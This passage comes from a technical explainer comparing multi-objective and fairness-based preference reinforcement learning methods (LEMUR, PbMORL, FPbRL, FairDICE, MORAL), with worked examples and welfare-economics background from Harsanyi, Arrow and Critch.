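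Adikari and colleagues use the welfare score only as a diagnostic. They write that LEMUR is meant to recover the available trade-offs, "not to prescribe which trade-off is fair". They leave to other work the normative questions of which welfare function to choose and whether it is legitimate to aggregate people's preferences at all.

### Why did averaging the rewards fail?

Adikari and colleagues see the averaged-reward agent's failure as support for their hypothesis that combining conflicting rewards into a single number harms performance. But every LEMUR policy also trains on a single number, its own weighted sum of the rewards. A policy that weighted the two teachers equally would train on the same average as this baseline, and two of the six policies start close to equal weights, with weights of 0.4 and 0.6.

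Two of the paper's other tests on Cheetah also count against the hypothesis. In the first, all six policies pursued the same fairness score instead of six different trade-offs, and the teachers' returns were about as high as before. In the second, the program drew a new random policy weighting for every update, so averaged over many updates, each policy was learning to serve both teachers equally. The returns were again comparable.

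The shared replay buffer seems to matter more. When Adikari and colleagues removed it, performance fell further than when they removed either the relabelling or the initial exploration. The averaged-reward agent had no other policies to share experience with, which may explain part of its failure. One could test this by training six policies on the averaged reward with a shared buffer in all four environments.

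The comparison with FPbRL has a similar complication. On the three environments with continuous movements, FPbRL kept its original training algorithm, PPO, which does not reuse old experience. LEMUR and the oracle both learned much more slowly on Cheetah when they used PPO, so some of the gap between LEMUR and FPbRL is probably due to the training algorithm and not to the fairness rule.

### Comparing the sets from LEMUR and PbMORL

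Hypervolume and sparsity compare whole sets of policies, so they suit LEMUR and PbMORL better than the single-policy baselines. The two methods differ clearly only on Hopper. The table gives means and standard deviations over five runs.

| Environment | Hypervolume, LEMUR | Hypervolume, PbMORL | Sparsity, LEMUR | Sparsity, PbMORL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LunarLander | 11,000 ± 348 | 10,900 ± 574 | 3.1 ± 2.7 | 4.1 ± 1.4 |
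| Hopper | 3.67 ± 0.28 million | 2.27 ± 0.03 million | 250 ± 6 | 1,068 ± 355 |
| Cheetah | 48.6 ± 1.3 million | 49.0 ± 1.2 million | 3,002 ± 1,581 | 4,129 ± 2,826 |
| MetaWorld | 2.40 ± 0.97 million | 3.03 ± 2.25 million | 429 ± 423 | 3,814 ± 3,619 |

On the other three environments the ranges overlap, and PbMORL has the higher average hypervolume on two of them. LEMUR's average sparsity is lower in every environment, but outside Hopper the spreads are too wide to conclude much from this.

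The MetaWorld results also show that hypervolume can be a poor measure of task success. FPbRL's single policy had a higher average hypervolume than LEMUR's six policies (2.90 million against 2.40 million), but it failed to close the drawer. LEMUR's success rate was the closest to the oracle's.

### How well the reward models match the teachers

The researchers also directly compared the learned rewards with the teachers' true rewards. The table below gives rank correlations between the two, first over single steps and then over whole runs.

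| Environment | Steps: LEMUR | Steps: PbMORL | Steps: FPbRL | Runs: LEMUR | Runs: PbMORL | Runs: FPbRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 0.945 | 0.512 | 0.648 | 0.856 | 0.343 | 0.933 |
| Cheetah | 0.710 | 0.701 | 0.512 | 0.898 | 0.903 | 0.633 |
| MetaWorld | 0.520 | 0.231 | 0.085 | 0.347 | 0.300 | 0.167 |

The paper gives no such figures for LunarLander. LEMUR does best on single steps in Hopper, is level with PbMORL on Cheetah, and is mediocre on MetaWorld. Its score of 0.347 there means that the learned reward orders about two-thirds of the pairs of runs correctly. FPbRL ranks whole runs in Hopper better than LEMUR does, although it does much worse on single steps.

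According to Adikari and colleagues, LEMUR's lead is largest on Hopper and MetaWorld because the teachers' profiles conflict most there. But MetaWorld and Cheetah use the same profiles, so this cannot explain why the lead is larger on MetaWorld than on Cheetah.

They also argue that PbMORL does worse because its single model has to average conflicting labels. That would happen if the model did not know the weighting behind each label. But the scripted teachers share the same hidden reward and differ only in how they weigh its components, so one vector reward can fit all their labels without averaging if each label comes with its weighting, as it does in the method of Mu and colleagues. The tie on Cheetah fits this reasoning, but the large gap on Hopper remains unexplained. Pooling labels could do more harm with human teachers, who may disagree about what counts as careful as well as how much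 care matters.

### Noise, fewer labels and more teachers

LEMUR's returns on Cheetah stayed reasonably high when up to 15% of labels were flipped at random, while PbMORL's got worse.

LEMUR also learned adequate policies from 260 labels per teacher, compared with the default of 3,900. Adikari and colleagues tried budgets from 260 to 5,200 and found that larger ones gave faster learning and better results. With 300 questions per teacher, segments of 1 or 35 steps gave faster progress at first, but returns levelled off after about 200,000 training steps, while 50-step segments led to further improvement. Picking the pairs the reward model was least certain about brought only a small gain over picking them at random.

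With three and then four teachers on Cheetah, LEMUR stayed close to the oracle for all of them, but it needed one more reward model per teacher. Cheetah's reward has only two components, speed and effort, so a third or fourth teacher can only want another mixture of them, not a new kind of trade-off. Six policies might cover the possibilities much less well if four teachers cared about four different things.

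The last of these tests made the two teachers' preferences differ more. On Cheetah, the researchers changed the teachers' profiles from 0.6 and 0.4 (and the reverse) to 0.75 and 0.25, then to 0.9 and 0.1. On a scale where a random policy scores 0 and the oracle scores 1, LEMUR stayed above 0.9 for both teachers at every level. On Hopper, it reached 81–87% of the oracle's return with the standard profiles and 86–97% when teacher B's weight on jumping rose from 0.5 to 0.8. The Hopper result is more informative because speed dominates both teachers' returns on Cheetah. LEMUR also stayed close to the oracle when the teachers nearly agreed, so keeping separate models seems to do little harm when they are unnecessary.

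### Averaging the parameters of two policies

One could get a range of trade-offs with less computation by training one policy for each teacher and averaging the two networks' parameters. Adikari and colleagues tried this on Cheetah. They trained two policies from the same initial parameters, one on teacher A's learned reward and the other on teacher B's, then mixed the parameters in different proportions.

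| Share of B's parameters | Return for teacher A | Return for teacher B |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2,332 | 1,485 |
| 40% | 1,029 | 636 |
| 50% | 820 | 498 |
| 60% | 896 | 546 |
| 80% | 2,428 | 1,548 |

Mixing the parameters of two policies produced bad policies instead of compromises. The even mixture was the worst for both teachers, and the results improved for both as the mixture got closer to either original policy. In a neural network, the effect of each parameter depends on the others, so the average of two networks that work in different ways may not work at all.

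Parameter averaging has worked on a similar task. In *Rewarded soups* (2023), a simulated humanoid first learned to run with a moderate penalty for effort. Two copies of its policy were then trained further, one with no penalty and the other with ten times the original penalty. Weighted averages of their parameters gave better trade-offs than a straight line between the two policies' returns, although a policy trained directly on an intermediate penalty was slightly better.

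Shared training most likely explains the difference. The humanoid's two policies were variations on one that could already run, so their parameters remained compatible. The two Cheetah policies shared only an untrained starting point and learned to run separately. The LEMUR experiment therefore shows that averaging separately trained policies can fail, but it doesn't show whether averaging would work on Cheetah after joint training. One could test this by training a single compromise policy and then adapting a copy of it to each teacher.

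### A test with two of the researchers

Adikari and colleagues also ran LEMUR on Cheetah with two of the paper's authors as human teachers. One had written instructions to prefer fast running, and the other to prefer calm, low-effort movement. They watched pairs of segments side by side as looping videos, and could pick one, call them equally good or skip pairs they could not compare. Each answered 200 questions over eight sessions, in less than 30 minutes altogether. At that pace, the default budget of 3,900 questions would take each teacher up to ten hours.

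For comparison, the researchers trained one policy on each person's labels alone. The first learned long, bounding strides, and the second learned a low, crouched gait that covered less ground. According to the paper, LEMUR's set included a policy that balanced the two styles. The two people's labels clearly reflected different preferences, perhaps more different than those of the scripted teachers, which both prioritized speed.

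The paper shows this result in pictures of the robot's movement and reports no score for either person's satisfaction. The teachers also knew the task and the method. Adikari and colleagues therefore describe the test as a proof of concept and recommend a larger study with independent participants.

### Doing without known weights

In its standard form, LEMUR needs the query weight behind each label, and it needs each teacher's profile to turn the reward model's output into a single reward. A scripted teacher has both built in, but people would find these numbers hard to supply, because they would have to know, for example, that they value speed at 0.6 and effort at 0.4.

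In *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems*, Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026) object that PbMORL burdens teachers by asking them to judge under a numerical weighting. The same objection applies to LEMUR's query weights.

Adikari and colleagues reply that known weights reduce the number of labels LEMUR needs, but that it can work without them. They tested this on Cheetah by removing the query weights and profiles and giving each teacher an ordinary reward model, made up of three networks that each output a single number. The agent still learned policies that improved steadily for both teachers, but the standard version of LEMUR had higher returns and varied less between runs.

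This simpler version is more realistic for human teachers, since it requires knowing only who gave each label. It also fits how Drago and colleagues class LEMUR, with methods that collect separate feedback for each objective and so reduce the problem to single-objective ones. But it loses information about why a teacher prefers a segment. The reward for the first neighbour would show that a delivery was good, but not whether that was because it was fast or because it was careful.

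Teachers can supply that information in words. In *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, Torne, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) let people name the qualities they care about, such as speed, carefulness or how well the robot places an object, and compare two runs on each quality. A single reward model takes the name of a quality as input and returns a reward for it. Over four real and two simulated manipulation tasks, the resulting policies did 38 percentage points better than methods that used only success signals or overall preferences. People don't have to assign numerical weights to the qualities to make these comparisons, but the comparisons don't provide those weights either.

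Drago and colleagues propose asking even less of the teacher, who sees two runs and chooses one of four answers: the first is better, the second is better, they are equally good, or they are *incomparable* because each is better in a different way. LEMUR let its human teachers skip such pairs, but this method treats the fourth answer as evidence that two objectives conflict. If the answers follow the proposed model, the method can recover a vector reward from them without weights or separate teachers. With two objectives, every policy that is best for some weighting of the learned rewards is also best for some weighting of the true ones. With three objectives, this guarantee is only approximate for some weightings, and with four or more there is no guarantee.

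## FPbRL: one policy chosen by a fairness rule

A vector reward does not determine which policy to run. PbMORL and LEMUR leave that choice to someone who enters a weighting or picks from a set. FPbRL (fairness-induced preference-based reinforcement learning) instead applies a fairness rule during training to produce a single policy. *Fairness in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Siddique, Sinha and Cao, 2023) introduced the method two years before PbMORL.

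### The generalized Gini rule

A *welfare function* combines the returns of several people or objectives into one score. Siddique and colleagues want theirs to have three properties:

- *Efficiency*: an outcome that Pareto-dominates another gets a higher score.
- *Equity*: moving some return from a better-off party to a worse-off one raises the score, as long as the amount moved is smaller than the gap between them. Economists call this the Pigou-Dalton principle.
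- *Impartiality*: the score stays the same if two parties swap returns.

The plain sum is efficient and impartial but not equitable, because (7, 3) and (5, 5) both add up to 10. The *generalized Gini* function, which the economist John Weymark described in 1981, has all three properties. Its formula is

G(u) = w₁u₍₁₎ + w₂u₍₂₎ + … + w_K u₍K₎

where u₍₁₎ is the lowest of the K returns, u₍₂₎ the next lowest and so on, and the weights are positive and get smaller from each rank to the next. The weights belong to ranks and not to particular objectives, so care gets the largest weight when the robot is careless and speed gets it when the robot is slow.

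FPbRL halves the weight from one rank to the next. With two objectives, the worse score gets a weight of 2/3 and the better one gets 1/3. Policies A and C then score 3.33, B scores 4 and D scores 3. The Gini rule therefore selects B, which no weighted sum of the objectives can select.

The three properties do not guarantee this result. Replacing A with B is not a transfer, because the total falls from 10 to 8, so the equity condition does not apply. If the worse score had a weight of 0.55, A and C would each score 4.5 and beat B, which wins only when that weight is above 0.6. Whoever sets the weights therefore decides how much total return to give up for balance, and Siddique and colleagues give no argument for halving the weights instead of shrinking them faster or slower.

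Impartiality is also easier to defend between people than between values. Two neighbours may have an equal claim on a delivery service, but speed and care have no such claims, so treating them equally makes sense only if a point of speed is worth as much as a point of care.

### How FPbRL learns

FPbRL repeats three steps:

1. The agent acts, and a teacher compares pairs of segments from its behaviour.
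2. A reward model with one output per objective adjusts its parameters to predict the teacher's labels.
3. A reinforcement learning algorithm, PPO, trains the policy to raise the Gini score of its expected returns.

In the second step, PbMORL would combine the outputs using a weighting that comes with the question. FPbRL uses the Gini function instead. If R₁ and R₂ are the learned vector returns of the two segments,

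P(teacher prefers segment 1) = e^G(R₁) / (e^G(R₁) + e^G(R₂)).

If the learned returns of two segments are (5, 1) and (3, 3), weights of 2/3 and 1/3 give Gini scores of 2.33 and 3. The model therefore predicts that the teacher will pick the second segment 66% of the time, although both segments total 6. Teachers do not have to work with numerical weights, but the formula assumes that they judge by this fairness rule.

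In the third step, PPO estimates for each objective which small change to the policy's parameters would raise that objective's return. FPbRL adds up these changes using the Gini weights. If the robot currently averages 6 for speed and 2 for care, the change that improves care gets a weight of 2/3 and the change that improves speed gets 1/3, and these weights swap if care overtakes speed.

Because the rule is impartial, it is impossible to tell from the labels which output stands for which value. A model that outputs speed first and care second predicts the same labels as one that outputs them in the reverse order. The order does not affect the policy, which is trained with the same impartial rule. But an operator who sees learned returns of 6 and 2 cannot tell whether the robot is fast and careless or slow and careful, and so cannot safely reuse the outputs with a different weighting. The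 labels may not even separate the two values. If every segment scored lower on care than on speed, every label would depend only on the same weighted sum, two parts care to one part speed.

The second and third steps also apply the rule to different things. The reward model scores each segment separately, whereas the policy is trained on average returns. Suppose each segment is a complete delivery. A teacher who follows the rule prefers a delivery under B, which scores 4, to one under A or C, which scores 3.33. But a robot that tosses a coin between A and C averages (5, 5), which scores 5. Training can therefore favour the coin toss, even though the teacher would prefer a delivery under B to either of its possible outcomes.

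### Otters, stones and traffic lights

Siddique and colleagues compared FPbRL with ordinary PPO and with a method that learns a single reward from preferences. They used scripted teachers and at least five random seeds.

The first task was to manage two endangered species, sea otters and the northern abalone they eat. The agent could introduce otters, act against poaching, control the number of otters, combine half-measures of the last two, or do nothing. The objectives were the two population densities. In the second task, the agent gathered gold, gems and stones on a 5 × 5 grid, where gold and gems were worth 1 each and stones 0.4. FPbRL had the highest Gini score and the most even returns on both tasks. On the second task, it was the only method that did not neglect the scarcest resource.

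The third task was to control the traffic lights at a simulated eight-lane junction, with the waiting time on each of the four approaches as a separate objective. FPbRL evened out the waits and shortened the longest one. The total waiting time was slightly longer than with the other methods because FPbRL gave more priority to lanes with fewer cars.

Only FPbRL trained on the Gini score, so its lead on that measure mainly shows that the training worked. The traffic result is more informative because it shows the downside of balance, which was small at this junction.

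It also depends on who counts as a party. In the junction task, the rule is impartial between roads rather than between drivers. Suppose 90 drivers arrive from the north and 10 from the east. If the lights make everyone wait 60 seconds, both roads do equally well. If northern drivers wait 40 seconds and eastern drivers 120, the average wait falls to 48 seconds, but the Gini rule ranks this outcome lower because the eastern road does so badly. Stanford's *Whose?*, a textbook chapter on preference learning, treats such technical choices as value judgements about whose preferences matter. In the gathering task, if one owner receives all the gold, gems and stones, it is hard to see why that owner should accept less gold for a balanced collection.

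In the 2026 journal version, Siddique et al. added scripted teachers that are short-sighted, deviate from the assumed preferences or give perturbed labels. They report that FPbRL still learned efficient and impartial policies. Short-sightedness is a particular threat to a fairness rule. Lee and colleagues simulate it by shrinking each reward more the further it falls from the end of the segment. With a 10% reduction per step, a reward ten steps before the end counts for about 35% of its original value. Such a teacher might conclude that a junction had neglected the north road because the north road's turn came first.

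### Sets of fair policies

People who want a different balance from the one FPbRL provides have to change the rule and train again. *Learning Fair Pareto-Optimal Policies in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Siddique, Li and Cao, 2025) addresses this by learning a set of policies, though from known rewards rather than comparisons. It replaces the weighted sum in envelope Q-learning with the Gini function and gives the network the Gini weights as input. A second version also uses the rewards earned so far, because an agent that has already served one objective well should now favour the other. A third version chooses actions at random with learned probabilities.

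The weights mean something different here than in ordinary envelope Q-learning. Siddique and colleagues sort them from largest to smallest and assign them to ranks rather than to particular objectives, so weights of 0.9 and 0.1 should mean the same as 0.1 and 0.9, even though the paper tests the two as different preferences. A user can ask for more or less protection of whichever objective is worst served, but cannot say that speed matters more than care. For the robot, nearly equal weights would lead to A or C, and very unequal weights to B.

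A convex coverage set does not always contain a policy with the highest possible Gini score, although the paper includes a proof that it does. In the robot example, the set consists of A and C, which each score 3.33, while B scores 4. The proof fails because it finds a best policy for each order of the weights separately and then treats these as a single policy. The result does hold if the robot may mix policies at random, because choosing between A and C by coin toss scores 5.

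In tests on species conservation, resource gathering and an online shop that advertises seven products, the new methods achieved the highest Gini scores. On resource gathering, the third version also had a larger hypervolume than envelope Q-learning (2.44 million against 1.75 million). The first version, which changed only the scoring rule, had 1.69 million, so the gain seems to come from using past rewards and randomising rather than from the fairness rule alone.

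Michailidis, Röpke and colleagues (2026) avoid choosing Gini weights. In *Scalable Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning with Fairness Guarantees using Lorenz Dominance*, they look for policies that no other policy *Lorenz-dominates*. One policy Lorenz-dominates another if its lowest return, the sum of its two lowest returns, and so on up to the total are all at least as high, and at least one is higher. For the robot, the lowest return and the total are 0 and 10 for A, 4 and 8 for B, and 3 and 6 for D. B dominates D, but neither A nor B dominates the other. A policy that Lorenz-dominates another scores higher under every choice of Gini weights, so this test discards only policies that no such rule would choose. The method outperformed common multi-objective approaches on transport planning in Xi'an and Amsterdam, particularly with many objectives.

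### FairDICE and the error in its code

*FairDICE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2025) trains one fair policy from a fixed dataset, which is useful where trial and error would be dangerous. Like the methods for finding sets of fair policies, it needs known rewards. A parameter α determines which welfare function scores the policy. At α = 0, the score is the sum of the returns. At α = 1, it is the sum of their logarithms, which ranks outcomes in the same order as their product. Economists call this the *Nash* rule. As α grows, the score approaches the worst-off rule, which depends only on the lowest return.

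FairDICE learns a weight for each objective along with the policy. Under the Nash rule, the weight is one divided by the objective's return, so returns of 10 and 2 lead to weights of 0.1 and 0.5. Training also penalises policies that stray too far from the behaviour recorded in the dataset. Without that penalty, the right weights may not identify the right policy. Kim and colleagues give an example with two actions, worth (1, 4) and (3, 1), where the best policy under the Nash rule takes the first action 58% of the time. Under the weights this solution implies, both actions score 2, so every mixture of them has the same weighted sum and the best one cannot be identified from it.

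Kim and colleagues trained an agent on 300 random runs in a small maze with three goals, each treated as a separate objective. When the agent maximised the sum of the three returns, it went to the nearest goal and got a total return of 0.086. Under the Nash rule, the total was 0.082 and the agent visited the goals almost equally often, scoring 0.996 on an evenness index where 1 means exact equality.

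Kim and colleagues also reported strong results on simulated robots, but these were wrong. Adema, Galliamov and colleagues (2026), in *[Re] FairDICE* found that an error in the code gave every recorded action the same weight, so the program imitated the data and the fairness rule had no effect on the policy. Kim and colleagues confirmed the error. FairDICE had also looked insensitive to β, the setting that controls how closely the policy follows the data, because the error stopped β from having any effect.

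After correcting the code, Adema and colleagues reproduced the main conclusions from the small discrete tasks. On the robots, most values of β made the method worse than plain imitation, although it clearly outperformed imitation on one dataset. Finding a good β requires testing policies in the real environment, which learning from a fixed dataset is meant to avoid. The corrected method could balance up to 100 objectives when the data came from a random policy, but not when it came from a policy that already favoured some groups.

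### Fair on average or fair each time

Researchers who work on fairness also disagree about whether to score average returns (SER) or single episodes (ESR). Fan, Peng and colleagues (2022), in *Welfare and Fairness in Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, score single episodes, so that a policy that is unfair in every episode does not count as fair just because the unfairness evens out on average. Siddique, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Policy Alignment for Fair Reinforcement Learning*, score average returns and argue that scoring single episodes cannot guarantee fair treatment. For the robot, scoring single episodes with the Gini rule favours B, and scoring averages favours the coin toss between A and C.

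The best policy can be found efficiently when the rule scores average returns, but finding it is harder when the rule scores episodes. Fan and colleagues proved that for the Nash rule, even in a small, fully known environment without chance, no efficient algorithm can get arbitrarily close to the best policy unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. In their proof, the agent hands out indivisible items one at a time, a problem already known to be this hard.

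Harsanyi proved that a group's utility must be a weighted sum of its members' utilities if two conditions hold. First, the members and the group all rank uncertain prospects by expected utility, which requires independence (mixing the same third prospect into two others never reverses their ranking). Second, the group always follows its members when they agree. Any other rule for combining the members' utilities breaks at least one of these conditions.

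The Gini rule shows this if the robot's two columns are the utilities of two neighbours instead of speed and care. Scoring single episodes ranks B above the coin toss, although both neighbours prefer the coin toss, from which each expects 5 rather than 4. Scoring averages is consistent with that preference but breaks independence, because it ranks B above both A and C, yet below a random choice between them.

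The economist Peter Diamond argued in 1967 that groups are right to break independence in such cases. A weighted sum with equal weights gives A, C and the coin toss the same score, but only the coin toss gives both neighbours a chance. This argument supports scoring averages more strongly when the same neighbours use the robot every day than when there is only one delivery.

Amartya Sen and John Weymark objected to treating Harsanyi's weighted sum as a sum of wellbeing, because utilities inferred from choices under risk don't necessarily measure how well off people are.

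### Comparing benefits between people

A group could try to avoid comparing its members' benefits by using only their rankings of the options. In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that this cannot work in general. With three or more options, no method can turn every possible combination of individual rankings into a consistent group ranking and also meet three conditions:

- If everyone prefers x to y, the group ranks x above y.
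- The group's ranking of x and y depends only on how people rank those two.
- No one person's preferences always prevail.

One solution is to give up the second condition, as the Borda count does. Another is to assume that people's preferences follow a pattern. If the options lie along a line and everybody likes an option less the further it is from their favourite in either direction, majority voting gives a consistent ranking. With an odd number of voters, the favourite of the voter in the middle beats every other option. People who judge by weighted sums fit this pattern when there are two objectives and the Pareto front bulges outwards. The robot's front does not bulge outwards, and the pattern fails. Someone who gives speed a weight of 0.55 scores A at 5.5, B at 4 and C at 4.5, so they prefer C to B even though B is closer to A, their favourite.

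Welfare functions avoid Arrow's conclusion in a third way, by using how much each person gains or loses as well as the rankings. But Sen showed in 1970 that the conclusion still holds if each person's scale has its own unit and zero. This is true of separately learned reward models, because comparisons don't determine each model's zero, and its unit depends on how consistently that teacher answered.

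The example of the two neighbours who both value speed and care shows how much this matters. Policies A, B, C and D are worth 8, 4, 2 and 3 to the first neighbour and 3, 4, 7 and 3 to the second. The table shows which policy each rule picks with these scores and after three changes of scale.

| Rule | Original scores | First neighbour's scores raised by 5 | Second neighbour's scores doubled | Both rescaled from 0 to 1 |
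|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | A | A | C | A and C tie |
| Nash | A | C | A | B |
| Gini (2/3 and 1/3) | A | C | A | A and C tie |
| Worst-off | B | C | A | B |

None of these changes alters what either neighbour prefers.

The rules fail in different columns because they rest on different assumptions:

- The *sum* assumes that a point is worth the same to everyone. It needs a common unit but not a common zero, and it ignores who already has more.
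- The *Nash* rule compares proportional gains, so doubling one person's return makes up for halving another's. Fan and colleagues count it as a practical advantage that nobody has to tune the units. But it needs a meaningful zero for each person, such as what they would get without an agreement.
- The *worst-off* rule assumes that we can tell who is doing worse. It then puts any gain for that person, however small, above any loss to others that leaves them better off than that person was.
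- The *Gini* rule needs both a common unit and comparable levels, as well as a decision about how steeply the weights fall.

Rescaling everyone's scores to run from 0 to 1 puts them on a common scale, but it assumes that everyone has the same amount at stake. That is implausible if one neighbour is waiting for insulin and the other for socks.

Some economists have doubted that such comparisons can be more than opinion. Lionel Robbins argued in the 1930s that no observation could show that one person's satisfaction was greater than another's. Harsanyi replied that people make these comparisons constantly, by imagining themselves in someone else's position. The insulin case supports Harsanyi, but we can make that comparison because we know the two neighbours' circumstances, and their labels on video clips do not contain this information.

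FPbRL partly avoids the problem because it fits the reward with a formula that includes the fairness rule. If the model added 5 to one neighbour's scores, a different neighbour would be worst off in some segments and the predicted labels would change. The labels therefore provide evidence about the neighbours' relative levels, and LEMUR's separate reward models lack this evidence. But the evidence comes from a teacher who has compared the neighbours' benefits on their behalf.

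### When people disagree about the facts

Harsanyi's theorem also assumes that everyone assigns the same probabilities to events. In *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, Critch (2017) studied a machine shared by two parties with different beliefs. He proved that if the machine's policy is efficient, meaning no other policy is better for both parties in each party's own judgment, the weights on their utilities must shift over time towards the party whose beliefs better predict what the machine observes.

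In his example, Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake. Each values a whole cake at 30, half a cake at 20 and no cake at 0. Alice is 90% sure that the cake will look red to the robot's sensors, and Bob is 90% sure that it will look green. If the robot always splits the cake, each gets 20. If it gives the whole cake to Alice when it looks red and to Bob when it looks green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27. Both therefore prefer the second policy, which is in effect a bet on the cake's colour.

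No fixed weights on their utilities produce a policy that both find as good as this one. The efficient policy multiplies each party's starting weight by the probability that party gave to the robot's observations. If the weights start equal and the cake looks red, their ratio becomes 0.9 to 0.1 in Alice's favour. Giving her the cake then scores 27, against 20 for splitting it and 3 for giving it to Bob. Even a small difference in accuracy builds up over time. If Alice gives a probability of 0.6 to what happens each day and Bob gives it 0.4, her weight is about 58 times his after ten days. When two parties have the same beliefs, their relative weights stay fixed and the result reduces to Harsanyi's weighted sum.

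The weights shift because both parties wanted the bet, and the proof does not assume that better forecasters deserve more trust. Bob's interests matter no less after the cake turns out to look red, and he may well object to the outcome. The philosopher and economist Philippe Mongin called this kind of agreement *spurious unanimity*, because the parties agree on the policy only because they disagree about the facts. If Alice and Bob agreed on a probability of 50%, each would expect 15 from the bet and both would rather split the cake. Critch assumes that they know each other's beliefs and still disagree, which rules out this remedy.

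Critch also lists problems that the theorem leaves open. The parties may gain by misreporting their beliefs or exaggerating how much a decision affects them, and either may walk away if it can do better alone. Efficiency also does not determine the starting weights, since a policy that serves only Alice and ignores Bob is efficient too.

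## Inferring the weights from people's choices

PbMORL and FPbRL both need someone to state weights as numbers. Several methods instead infer the weights by looking for those that make a person's choices most likely. Cherukuri and Lala's algorithm does this when the vector returns are already known. Other methods also learn the rewards, choose which questions to ask, or sort people into groups with similar priorities.

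### Updating a weighting one answer at a time

Suppose a customer's weight on speed is 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 or 0.8, and each is equally likely at first. The customer then says that policy A, which scores 10 for speed and 0 for care, is better than policy C, which scores 0 for speed and 10 for care. We use Bayes' rule to update the probabilities, multiplying each one by the chance that a customer with that weight would give this answer, then rescaling the results to add up to one.

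The Bradley-Terry formula gives the probability of each choice. With a speed weight of 0.6, A scores 6 and C scores 4, so the customer picks A with probability 0.88. With a speed weight of 0.4, the scores swap and the probability of picking A falls to 0.12.

| Speed weight | Before any answer | After choosing A over C | After also choosing C over B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 25% | 0.1% | 0.4% |
| 0.4 | 25% | 6.0% | 15.7% |
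| 0.6 | 25% | 44.0% | 66.1% |
| 0.8 | 25% | 49.9% | 17.8% |

After one answer, the probability that speed has more than half the weight rises from 50% to 94%. But that answer barely helps distinguish a weight of 0.6 from one of 0.8, because customers with either weight would usually choose A. Asking the customer to choose between B and C works better. The two policies tie at 4 points each if the weight is 0.6, but B leads 4 to 2 if it is 0.8. If the customer picks C, 0.6 becomes much more likely than 0.8.

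### MORAL: rewards from demonstrations, weights from comparisons

*MORAL* (Peschl, Zgonnikov and colleagues, 2022) combines this kind of update with learned rewards. Several experts first demonstrate behaviour that follows different norms, such as helping people or keeping a place clean. One person's answers to comparison questions then determine how much each norm should count.

MORAL learns a reward from each expert's demonstrations by *inverse reinforcement learning*, which infers a reward that would explain the expert's behaviour. A network learns to distinguish the expert's behaviour from an agent's, while the agent learns to behave so that the network can't tell them apart. This produces a reward function for each expert and a policy that imitates that expert. Engineers can add their own reward for the agent's main task.

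The learned rewards may have very different scales, and a reward with huge numbers could let a single answer rule out most weightings. MORAL therefore divides each one by the return that the imitating policy earns from it. Then it repeats three steps:

1. PPO trains the policy on the average of all possible weightings, each counted by its current probability. At the start, all weightings within a fixed range are equally likely.
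2. During training, a program samples pairs of the agent's recent runs and keeps the pair whose answer is hardest to predict.
3. The person says which run is better, and the program updates the probabilities.

For the second step, the program calculates how likely each answer is, averaged over the current probabilities. The pair's score is the probability of the less likely answer. After the customer has chosen A over C, the score is 11% for asking about A and C again, 9% for A and B, and 33% for B and C, so the rule would pick B and C from these three. Taken literally, the rule would give two identical runs the highest possible score, 50%, even though the answer would reveal nothing.

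### The emergency and delivery experiments

Peschl and colleagues tested MORAL with scripted teachers in two grid worlds. In *Emergency*, the agent has 75 steps on a 6 × 6 grid to help six lost people and operate a fire extinguisher. The only hand-written reward was 0.1 for each step at the extinguisher. MORAL used 50 demonstrations by another trained agent to learn the reward for helping people. The teacher always preferred the run that saved more people, and considered the fire only when two runs saved the same number.

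With 25 questions, MORAL's agent saved 5.76 people on average and spent 40 steps at the extinguisher. The single-reward method of Christiano and colleagues used 1,000 questions and saved 5.62 people, but spent 12 steps at the extinguisher. MORAL had an advantage because it also had the demonstrations and the hand-written reward, while the older method had to learn both tasks from comparisons alone.

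The teacher's strict priority never trades one value for another, but a weighted sum can imitate it in a task this small. If the weights make saving one person worth more than 75 steps at the extinguisher, the run that saves more people always scores higher.

*Delivery* takes place on a 16 × 16 grid with 12 delivery points, 12 people who need help, 12 dirty tiles and 8 vases that break if the agent steps on them. The agent has 50 steps, so it cannot do everything. For training, the agent had a hand-written reward for deliveries and two sets of demonstrations, one of helping people and one of cleaning tiles. Both sets of demonstrators tried to avoid the vases. The teacher wanted deliveries, help and cleaning in a certain ratio, such as 3:1:1, and preferred whichever of two runs came closer to it.

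Peschl and colleagues tried every ratio of the numbers 1, 2 and 3, again asking 25 questions for each. Most of the policies came very close to the requested ratio, and few were dominated by others. The policies that put more weight on deliveries broke more vases, because the hand-written reward ignored vases.

This teacher preferred runs whose ratio of deliveries, people helped and tiles cleaned was closest to a target, rather than runs with the highest weighted sum. With a target of 3:1:1, it would prefer a run with three deliveries, one person helped and one tile cleaned to a run with six, two and three, although the second run achieves more on every count. MORAL assumes a weighted sum but still coped with this teacher. However, the evaluation uses the same ratio, so it also ignores how much the agent got done.

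In a further test, the teacher tried to make the agent break vases by always preferring the run in which it broke more. MORAL used only the two rewards learned from demonstrations, and the number of broken vases still fell during training. Both rewards discouraged breaking vases and the weights could not be negative, so no weighting could encourage it. This protects against a malicious teacher, but it also means that someone with a good reason to reject a norm shared by all the demonstrators cannot do so by answering comparisons.

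Choosing the questions worked better than asking random ones. The policies matched the requested ratios better as the number of chosen questions grew, whereas 50 random questions gave worse results than 25. Even when 30% of the answers were random, chosen questions did slightly better than random questions with perfect answers. *Active Learning MPC Objective Functions from Preferences* (El Hasnaouy, Krupa and colleagues, 2026) found a similar benefit for controllers that repeatedly plan a short way ahead. Its method chose pairs for which the answer was hard to predict and which differed from earlier pairs, which makes near-duplicate questions less likely.

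Peschl and colleagues acknowledge that technical methods alone cannot settle which values an agent should have. MORAL's rewards stay fixed after the demonstrations, which may explain its decline on Hopper in the LEMUR tests. AMPLe, a 2025 method described in *Objective-Conditioned Active Preference Learning for Multi-Objective Alignment* (2026), also infers a user's weights from comparisons, but uses them to personalise a language model's answers without training it further.

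### Grouping people by their weightings

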